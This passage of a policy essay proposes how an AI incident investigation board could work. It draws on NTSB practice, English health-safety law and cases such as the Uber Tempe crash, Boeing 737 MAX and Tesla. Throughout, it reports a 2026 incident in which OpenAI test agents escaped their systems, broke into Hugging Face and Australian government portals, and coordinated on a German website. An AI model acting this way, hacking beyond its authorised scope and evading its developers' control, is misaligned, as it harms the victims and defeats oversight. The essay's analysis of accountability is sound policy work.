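| An engineer's interview with the board | Witness statement | Protect it, with use immunity if the board compelled the answers |
| Staff messages sent before the incident | Airline's internal paperwork | Protect the board's copy, but let others demand the company's originals |
| Agent transcripts and activity logs | Flight data and wreckage | Same as staff messages |
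| Agent reasoning logs | Cockpit voice recording, but only on the surface | Same as activity logs |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Wreckage | Allow supervised tests, but do not release copies |
| Users' conversations | Passengers' private information | Remove identities, and let users obtain their own conversations |
| The board's drafts and internal opinions | Investigators' analysis | Protect them, but publish the test results |

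The law protects cockpit recordings partly for the pilots' privacy and partly so that they will talk freely during a flight. Reasoning logs most closely resemble cockpit conversation, since both may show why somebody or something acted, but neither reason for protection applies to an agent working through a task. Without protection, however, developers might change what they record and how long they keep it.

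Singh's reasoning about the Shoreham cameras can also be applied to AI developers' logs. Developers keep most logs for commercial reasons, such as finding faults and improving their products, so they would probably go on keeping them even if courts could see them. They might be quicker to abandon extra monitoring set up purely to study safety. Regulators could require the most important kinds of such monitoring, and the statute could protect voluntary reports about what the rest revealed.

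Logs also contain a lot of information about people. Ezell and colleagues note that investigators may need an agent's browser history and the prompts users typed, either of which could reveal somebody's illness or business plans. Logs can also include what staff wrote. For example, an engineer might have told a coding agent that he was skipping a check to meet a deadline. He wrote this before he had any dealings with the board, so it is not a witness statement, and Reyes should be able to use it. The statute could still stop his employer from using the board's copy to discipline him.

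Staff messages should also stay available in lawsuits, because protecting them would deprive claimants of evidence that courts can already demand. If fear of lawsuits makes staff write less, the board can ask about the gaps in interviews.

Investigators can examine model weights to find out what went wrong, as they would examine an aircraft's wreckage. Unlike a wrecked aircraft, the model can still be run by anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power. Releasing the weights could give a competitor the developer's main product or let an attacker repeat the incident. Reyes's expert needs to test the agent but doesn't need a copy of it, so a court could order supervised tests on secure computers.

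The board may also question the agent itself after the incident. Although this would resemble an interview, the board would do better to treat the answers as test results and publish them in the factual report. It could put the same question to the same version of the agent many times, and the answers might not describe what happened during the original run.

### Individuals and companies

HSSIB's protection covers everything it holds, whether it came from a nurse or from the hospital that employs her. An AI statute should treat individual witnesses and companies differently. An engineer can lose his job or his liberty over an honest answer, whereas a large developer has lawyers, and the board can compel it to produce the most important evidence.

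Companies' voluntary reports of near misses still need some protection. The statute could prevent anyone from using such a report as an admission in a damages case, while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence.

The engineer also needs protection from his employer during the interview. A company lawyer sitting beside him will hear everything he says, even if the statute protects the recording. He should be able to bring his own lawyer and keep the company's out. Under England's Act, giving information to HSSIB does not breach a duty of confidence. A similar clause would let an AI engineer answer despite a non-disclosure agreement.

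### Trade secrets and security

The board should have access to trade secrets, though they need protection from competitors and the public. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of training changes that had each seemed beneficial. An outside investigator could not have tested that explanation without seeing the changes.

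Courts can also see trade secrets under conditions like those in the Shoreham order, which named the people who could receive the film and specified what they could use it for. The police's breach shows that someone should check whether recipients follow the conditions. A court could require each recipient to certify that they have deleted their copies, with a penalty for lying.

Material that would help an attacker is riskier to store. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reporting systems could leak data or be attacked. A board with logs from every major developer would be an attractive target. It could reduce the risk by examining model weights and the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises and taking away only what it needed.

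But the developer could then alter the evidence. The board should therefore record a cryptographic hash of each important file at the start of an inquiry. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so the board could later recompute it to check that the developer still had the same version.

### Material handed over to hide it

A developer might also try to use the safe space to hide its records. It could send the board 40,000 internal messages on the first day and then tell Reyes that they were all protected. This would fail under the English Act, because the restrictions apply to HSSIB's copies. HSSIB's *Sharing information* points out that other organisations can still use their own legal powers to seek the original records from whoever holds them.

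This safeguard disappears if the board has the only copy, as the Canadian board did. An AI board should normally take copies and require the company to preserve the originals. If it has to take the only copy, for example because the company's system is about to overwrite a log, it should return a complete copy as soon as it can. The company should then have to treat that copy as its own in any lawsuit.

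A harder case is a company that conducts its own investigation and labels every page as prepared for the board. If the label were enough, the statute would protect the reports that companies' lawyers most want to hide. The statute should therefore protect only voluntary near-miss reports and answers to the board's specific questions. The company's own investigation should remain subject to the ordinary rules on legal privilege.

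### Crime and immediate danger

HSSIB may give protected material to investigators or prosecutors on its own initiative only for offences against the inquiry itself, such as lying to it or leaking from it. If an interview revealed a possible manslaughter, the police would have to apply to the High Court for the material. A general exception for crime would put almost any interview about a fatal accident at risk of disclosure, because investigators can rarely rule out a crime at the start.

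A narrow exception for deliberate harm is easier to defend. If an engineer tells the board that he opened the route on purpose so that the agent could attack a rival, the board should be able to tell the police that they need to investigate. It could give them enough information to start without handing over the recording, and a judge could decide whether they get more.

The board should be able to warn people of a danger without waiting for a judge's decision. HSSIB's chief investigator may disclose material to address a "serious and continuing risk", but only to somebody able to deal with it and only as far as necessary. If the engineer mentioned that another company was using the same faulty test software, an AI board with this power could warn that company within the hour, without saying who had told it. The word "continuing" might not cover a dangerous model that is due for release next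 week and has not yet put anyone at risk, so a drafter should write "continuing or imminent".

### The charge of secrecy

People harmed in an incident may feel that a safe space protects everyone except them. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, written by a claimants' solicitor, describes a client who had asked HSSIB's predecessor for documents shortly before the new Act passed. The solicitor thought the client had an arguable right to them under the old law, but wrote that the Act "casts a cloak of secrecy" over the investigator's work, even towards patients.

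The complaint is partly justified. A patient who wants to check HSSIB's conclusions against an interview has to go to the High Court, which is expensive, and may not know what to ask for. But the Act requires HSSIB to publish its findings of fact and its analysis, and to send a draft to anyone it believes the report could harm. HSSIB may also publish protected material if the benefit to patient safety outweighs the likely effect on future witnesses and on efforts to improve care. Canada's board similarly quoted the Halifax cockpit recording in its public report.

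An AI board could make this easier by publishing a list of the records it has used, the dates they cover and who holds the originals, but not the names of the people it interviewed. The statute could also let a designated judge decide requests for protected material from written submissions, with no fee for people who were harmed. Reyes might not need to make such a request, because if the list showed that the developer held the agent's logs for the night it deleted her files, her lawyer could demand them from the developer directly.

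## Running the inquiry alongside police, regulators and private lawsuits

After a serious incident, detectives, regulators, state attorneys general and congressional committees may all want the same logs from the developer as Reyes's lawyer, and may want to question the same engineers. The board's statute has to settle who goes first, who may run tests that alter the evidence, and when the board must defer to the police.

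### Who gets the evidence first

Under the regulation reproduced on FindLaw, the NTSB's priority over other federal agencies includes the right to access the wreckage and interview witnesses first. Other agencies can still investigate and ask the airline and its staff for information directly.

The order in which investigators examine evidence matters a great deal when the evidence is a single physical object. If a laboratory cuts a cracked bolt in half to study the fracture, nobody else can examine the whole bolt, which is why the NTSB alone controls testing and must preserve evidence as far as it can. Logs can be copied, so the board, the FBI and a state prosecutor could each have an identical set on the same day.

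Priority is therefore most useful to an AI board for evidence that nobody can copy later, such as a witness's first account or the test system before the developer repaired it. A developer will rightly want to close an open network route within hours. The statute could require the developer to save a complete image of the system first, unless the delay would let an attack continue.

The NTSB has no such priority over the states. When it chooses to investigate a highway crash, the U.S. Code's *General authority* has it work "concurrent with any State investigation" and requires both sides to coordinate so that each gets the information it needs in time. A federal AI board would need a similar rule, because state attorneys general were among the first to make formal demands after the Hugging Face attack.

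### When the board gives way to the police

If the US Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, determines that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the board must give up its investigative priority to the FBI. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the board can still continue its own investigation.

Congress added this rule in 2000, after a difficult joint inquiry into the explosion of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people off Long Island in July 1996. The FBI, which suspected a bomb or a missile, took charge of interviewing witnesses and restricted the NTSB's use of FBI notes. After 16 months, the FBI closed its criminal inquiry without finding evidence of a crime. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank.

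The word "intentional" keeps most accidents with the NTSB, because suspected negligence doesn't trigger the handover. That test works less well for AI. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal said its agents' break-ins "could be considered a federal crime" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The agents were trying to get in, but that doesn't show that any person meant them to. An AI statute should make the handover depend on evidence that a person intended the harm. It could also require the Attorney General to renew the decision every 90 days, so that the board regains priority if the suspicion weakens.

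The board can give prosecutors logs and test results without much difficulty. Interviews are harder, even when use immunity protects the witness, because a compelled answer can damage a prosecution already under way. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide involved in secret arms sales to Iran, immunity for his testimony. A jury later convicted him of three felonies, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him.

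A board that interviews people in private faces less of this risk. It should still warn prosecutors before it compels answers from somebody they suspect, and give them perhaps 14 days to seal a dated copy of the evidence they already have. They could then show that the evidence didn't come from the interview.

### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise by making other organisations "parties" to its investigations. The FAA is a party by law. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the board has complete discretion over which others to admit, and it admits only those that can supply expertise. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Their specialists help gather the facts under the direction of NTSB investigators.

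A party to an NTSB investigation cannot send a lawyer, or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Its representatives certify on the NTSB party form that they are taking part to assist the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. They also acknowledge on the form that facts they learn may eventually be used in a lawsuit.

Taking part in an investigation gives companies an advantage in later lawsuits. A manufacturer's engineer may spend months with the wreckage and know which part is suspect long before the lawyer for a victim's family sees any of the evidence. Even an engineer who promises not to help prepare the company's defence will remember what he saw. Parties to the investigation may also propose findings to the board. In the late 1990s, a study the NTSB commissioned from RAND, a research organisation, warned that parties expecting lawsuits had conflicts of interest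 and recommended using independent experts more.

The usual defence of the system is that nobody understands the equipment as well as the parties do. Parties also watch each other, since an engine maker will object if an airline tries to blame the engine without good evidence. That check could be missing in an AI case. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had built the agents, designed the test conditions and run the systems the agents escaped from.

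The board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. While the NTSB was still investigating, Tesla published its own account, stressing that Huang had had time to react and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April the board removed Tesla as a party for releasing investigative information before the board had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw so it could speak publicly.

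The NTSB finished its investigation without Tesla as a party. In February 2020 it reported that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. But the threat of removal does little to deter a company that would rather talk to the press than to investigators, and removing the company deprives the NTSB of its engineers' help. In 2024 the NTSB chose a milder penalty for Boeing, which had discussed unreleased details of a door-panel failure with reporters. Boeing stayed a party but lost access to the information the investigation produced.

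An AI board could use the party system with three changes. It should be able to subpoena the logs and run the agent without the developer's help, so that it could expel the developer and still continue the investigation. It should also admit technical staff from the organisation that was attacked, who have good reason to challenge a convenient explanation. People like Reyes, who have no relevant expertise, could jointly nominate an independent specialist, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the developer's engineers.

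Trade secrets need more care in AI investigations than in aviation. The regulation on FindLaw allows the NTSB to share one party's confidential information with the other parties, while protecting it as far as possible. An AI board should have to show that a rival developer needs such information before sharing it, even if the rival is a party to the investigation.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

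A fatal crash in Arizona shows that an investigation, a prosecution and a civil claim can reach different results. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

The Tempe police and the NTSB investigated the crash at the same time. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and had not used her phones until after the crash. The police used search warrants to get streaming records, which indicated that a television show had been playing on her phone. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it. A board that relied only on voluntary interviews might never have learned about the streaming.

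The NTSB reported in November 2019 that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the software to wait a second after recognising an emergency before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

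The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to protect against the inattention that automation encourages, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car some months earlier, and its managers seldom checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, as a further factor.

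By then the other decisions about Uber had been made. It had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave little explanation in her letter. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

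Only Vasquez faced punishment for a crash to which her employer had contributed. That can seem unfair, and the NTSB could not change it. But without the board's investigation, the public would probably have learned much less about Uber's part, because Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber early and prosecutors did not charge the company. The board also published its findings more than three and a half years before the criminal case ended. If it had waited for the case to end, other companies would have gone on testing cars without those findings.

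### The proceedings after July 2026

OpenAI faced many more inquiries after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and none had finding causes as its only purpose. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter from 15 attorneys general that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on 3 August. The letter listed 11 classes of material that OpenAI had to preserve or risk court sanctions, including any internal investigation of the incident and any concern or recommendation about safeguards for testing. This protected useful evidence, but it also gave every engineer at OpenAI reason to think that a frank note about what went wrong might end up in court.

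Alabama went further on 24 August, announcing a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Members of Congress had meanwhile started asking questions. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, and the company replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released its logs or described the earlier incidents in May and June. He also noted that the reply did not name any law enforcement or government agency with which OpenAI had shared information.

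Senator Hawley opened his inquiry on 9 September. In one letter, he asked OpenAI to help explain the incident and to help establish who should pay for it. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he wanted internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. He also complained about the outside investigators' limited visibility and asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

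The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began its inquiry in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The request probably covers OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack in July, since that was a security incident. Curi reported that other AI organisations would get demands later. The inquiry is about whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, not why the attack happened.

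California's inquiry focused more directly on the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders to stop the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations.

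In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". But OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

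According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta was entitled to put the admission in the fifth paragraph of his lawsuit, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that OpenAI's candid answer was used against it. On the other hand, the public learned the larger number only because an enforcer had demanded information.

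### The same months with a board

Suppose Congress had created an AI investigation board before July 2026 with the NTSB's priority over other federal agencies, its own subpoena power, a safe space for interviews, and separate factual and final reports. The events in the first column of the table are real, and everything else is invented.

| Real event | The board holds | It shares | It withholds |
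|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack and OpenAI identifies its agents | Both companies' logs and an image of the test system | Warnings to other developers, and evidence for the FBI on whether a person directed the attack | Details of software flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| 3–24 August: attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve records, and Alabama issues a subpoena | The first interviews with engineers | An index of the records, showing who has the originals | The interviews and its own copies of OpenAI's records |
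| 9–30 September: Hawley's inquiry and hearing | Results from rerunning the agents | A public factual report, and a briefing for senators | The interviews and unfinished analysis |
| 14 October: FTC subpoenas | Interviews with managers about earlier warnings | The factual report and help in understanding it | Compelled answers |
| 16 November: California sues | A draft of the final report | New facts, published for everyone at once | The draft and the interviews |

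The biggest gain would have come in the first two weeks. Before 3 August, the board could have interviewed engineers and asked why the earlier warnings went no further. The attorneys general's letter that day gave OpenAI's lawyers good reason to tell staff to say little. The board would also have chosen what period to investigate, so it could have traced the agents' activity back to May and forward past 13 July, when METR's agreed scope ended.

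Some of the evidence was outside OpenAI. Blumenthal's letter described nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. The site's owner could have deleted the posts at any time. The board could have copied the public pages on the day it learned of them, but it would have needed help from German authorities to get the server's private records, because an American subpoena would not have been enough.

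The board would have had less effect on the later proceedings. It could have interviewed the engineers before the FTC did, but the FTC could still have asked OpenAI for its originals, along with marketing documents the board didn't need. Hawley would have had a factual report for his hearing, but he could still have demanded that Altman explain himself. A Senate committee could also have subpoenaed the board, so the statute should say whether committees may see protected interviews and limit any such access to closed sessions.

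California could have sued on the same day. The board's federal priority would not have bound the state, and Bonta could have demanded the logs from OpenAI. If the board had counted the 80 incidents from the logs and put the number in its factual report, he would not have needed OpenAI's admission about them either.

The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of evidence, however, applies to claims for damages, and California is asking for penalties, restitution and court orders. If Congress had copied the NTSB's wording for an AI incident board, California could still have offered the board's final report as evidence of fault. A statute meant to prevent this has to name civil penalty and public nuisance cases.

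### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Lost evidence is the easiest failure to detect. When the NTSB asked Boeing for security-camera footage of work on the door panel that later failed, Boeing had already overwritten it, as it routinely did after 30 days. An AI board should publish how often it requests records that no longer exist. If the number is high, either the duty to keep records is too weak or the board sends preservation notices too late.

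Witnesses may also stop talking on legal advice. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, Robert Kaluza, one of BP's supervisors on the rig, refused to testify to the official inquiry, citing his right against self-incrimination. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in 2012 but dropped those charges in 2015, and a jury acquitted him of the remaining charge in 2016. His silence was sensible, but it deprived investigators of an important witness. If engineers at an AI company keep refusing interviews even though the statute gives them use immunity, they probably don't trust the protection, and the board should find out why.

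The same disaster shows that litigation can delay findings for years. Transocean, which owned the rig, refused to comply with subpoenas from the Chemical Safety Board and argued that the board had no jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the last volumes of its report came out in April 2016, six years after the explosion. AI developers may replace a model within months, so findings that late would describe a system no longer in use.

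A statute can limit the delay by requiring a factual report within, say, 60 days and an explanation to the legislature if the final report takes more than a year. Courts should be able to postpone publication only for a short, fixed period, and only if a judge finds that publishing the report would seriously prejudice a jury trial. Otherwise a developer could keep the board's findings from its competitors and the public by continuing to litigate.

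## Meeting demands from victims, courts and legislators for a finding of fault

A good factual report would tell Dana Reyes how the agent reached her clients' records and why nobody had blocked that route. If she then asked whether the developer had done wrong, a no-blame board could only say that somebody else must decide that. This can sound evasive to someone who has lost most of her clients, and legislators will hear the same complaint from people with much worse losses.

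### The case for finding fault

People who have been harmed usually want more than an explanation. The finding "The network route was open" describes the accident without assigning fault. If managers knew that the route was open and kept testing to save a week, they wronged Reyes, and she has a reasonable claim to hear someone with authority say so. A settlement doesn't fully replace that, because a company can pay one without admitting anything.

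Finding fault may also prevent accidents. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%. It prevents $3 million of harm a year on average, so it is worth having. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will buy the precaution, but one that expects to pay for only half won't, because it would be spending $2 million a year to save $1.5 million. Anything that makes fault harder to prove, including a report bar, could therefore make accidents more likely.

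Several senators made this argument in 2026, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senator Dick Durbin had used it to support an earlier bill that would classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office, Durbin said that letting victims sue would force companies "to develop their products with safety in mind".

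In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice liability in JAMA. Most of the studies found no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care. But most doctors have insurance, and their premiums often depend more on their specialty than on their own record. A large AI developer that pays its own damages might respond more strongly to the risk of liability, but nobody has yet measured this.

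The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a few rich developers are not like pilots or nurses. Aviation's tolerance of honest mistakes developed for individuals who misread a dial or misheard an instruction. Punishing them achieves little, because they didn't choose to make the mistake, and pilots already risk their own lives in a crash. A developer chooses how many people watch its tests and how long to delay a release, and it saves money by using fewer people and releasing sooner. Liability is most likely to influence decisions like these. The no-blame approach is therefore much easier to justify for an engineer who skipped a check than for the company that set the engineer's schedule.

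### Who would be liable under which law

Anyone who tells victims to seek a finding of fault elsewhere needs to know whether the law would allow anyone to make one. American lawyers disagreed about this throughout the autumn of 2026.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires prosecutors to prove that somebody knew the access was unauthorised and intended it. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly say it hadn't known they were capable of it.

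Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, but knowing that an agent might break in is different from intending it to. It is closer to recklessness, which means taking a risk one knows to be unreasonable.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, described the gap to the Senate. He said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's summer, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit, because the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because there may be no human intent to attribute.

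Ohm was more optimistic about civil claims. He told senators that state negligence and product-liability law and the rules against unfair and deceptive business practices might already apply, though he expected "a lot of confusing case law", Liu reported. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wanted Congress to let people sue under the hacking law when an agent attacks them. That law already allows some private lawsuits, but only over violations of it, so a claimant today faces the same problem with intent as a prosecutor.

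Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the hacking law. Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

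Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further on civil liability. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under the draft, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In the same article, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards with nobody legally responsible.

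*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House committee on 2 December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions". He said people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. The law could require them to do all this with reasonable care. His description fits what is known of the July attack, in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. It also counters the excuse Hawley mocked in September, when he complained that executives call their product out of control and then deny responsibility for it.

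Chilson and Weil can both be right. A careless developer may be liable for negligence, but if an agent does serious damage and nobody can show intent or carelessness, the victim may have no claim.

The table applies each rule to the engineer who skipped a check before the agent deleted Reyes's records.

| Rule | What somebody has to prove | Does the skipped check matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law as it stands | A person intended the unauthorised access | Very little, because it suggests carelessness |
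| Ordinary negligence law | The developer's carelessness caused the loss | Yes, a great deal |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | The developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Yes, and it could support a criminal charge |
| Trahan's draft | The developer's AI caused the harm | No |
| Ohm's strict liability | The agent caused serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | No, but Reyes's loss would not qualify |

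These differences affect how a board should treat its witnesses. Under strict liability, an engineer's admission that he skipped the check adds little to what the company owes, because it would have to pay anyway (though a jury might still add punitive damages). Strict liability is therefore fairly compatible with a no-blame board. Hawley and Murphy's bill would instead make criminal charges depend on what people at the company should have known and done. If Congress passed that bill and also created a board, engineers would need use immunity before they could sensibly talk to the board.

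Negligence law also gives AI developers a reason not to look too closely at their logs, because they may one day need to argue that they could not have known what a user planned. A woman has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company's defence is that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

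### When the victim is a government

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

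Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and complained about the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI said it had waited in order to investigate and give a full account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its agents had also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted Sam Altman's absence.

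The tabled documents also embarrassed the government. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about it. The public learned this because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

The case gives some support to both sides. Political pressure produced an apology, a public hearing and a detailed timeline within about three months, which is faster than most accident investigations. But the early demands focused on OpenAI's delay. A board looking for causes would have asked from the start how a warning gets from a company to the official who can act on it, and would have found weaknesses on both the company's side and the official's.

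A legislature can also deal with one kind of fault, late notice, in advance. A statute could require a developer to notify an affected organisation within 72 hours of confirming a breach, even if it doesn't yet understand what happened, and to telephone a named contact as well as send an email. A regulator could then punish a late notice without arguing about whether 29 days was reasonable. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but the warning set no deadline.

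### Whether another body will find fault

Supporters of no-blame investigation usually reply that separation only moves the finding of fault to another body. The NTSB could not punish Uber for its part in Elaine Herzberg's death, but a prosecutor could have tried to. This reply is sound if a regulator or court has the legal power and money to act, and enough evidence to succeed. Otherwise, victims are left without a finding of fault.

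The doubts about the hacking law show that the power may be missing. Civil law has gaps too. Many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Reyes might have to argue that her deleted files were property. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may clarify part of the law. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems but not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California filed its own case in November.

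Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham who has worked for New York's attorney general, thinks the authorities already have enough power and should use it. She told Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, that law enforcement normally investigates once there is evidence of a possible crime. She thinks the strongest tool available is the power to dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law.

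#### The Boeing families

The families of people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes have long faced that problem. The crashes killed 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. Investigators fairly quickly identified the role of MCAS, flight-control software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

Many of the families also wanted a criminal trial. In January 2021 the US Justice Department, without consulting them, instead agreed to defer prosecuting Boeing for conspiracy to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the families. In October 2022 a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the dead were victims of a crime, which gave their representatives a legal right to take part in the case.

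After a door panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department stopped seeking a conviction in return for further payments and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the new agreement failed to hold Boeing properly to account. The only person prosecutors had tried, one of the two technical pilots, had been acquitted in 2022.

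The civil cases did not establish what Boeing's executives had known. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopia crash, and the families gave up punitive damages. The families therefore did not have to prove fault, but the remaining trials were about how much Boeing should pay.

Prosecutors chose to settle even though they had the power, the money and a signed admission, so none of this was caused by accident investigators declining to assign blame. A board that found fault might have given the families an official statement of who was responsible, but it couldn't have forced a trial. It would also have had to rely on evidence from engineers who knew that its purpose was to blame somebody. Requiring prosecutors to consult the families before agreeing to a settlement would have been a better remedy.

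#### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows what claimants can do without an accident board's findings. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

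The best evidence was a package of data the car recorded around the moment of the crash. Tesla told the claimants' lawyers that it did not have the package. The lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer and found signs that the computer had sent the package to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found the package on its servers. At the trial, Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

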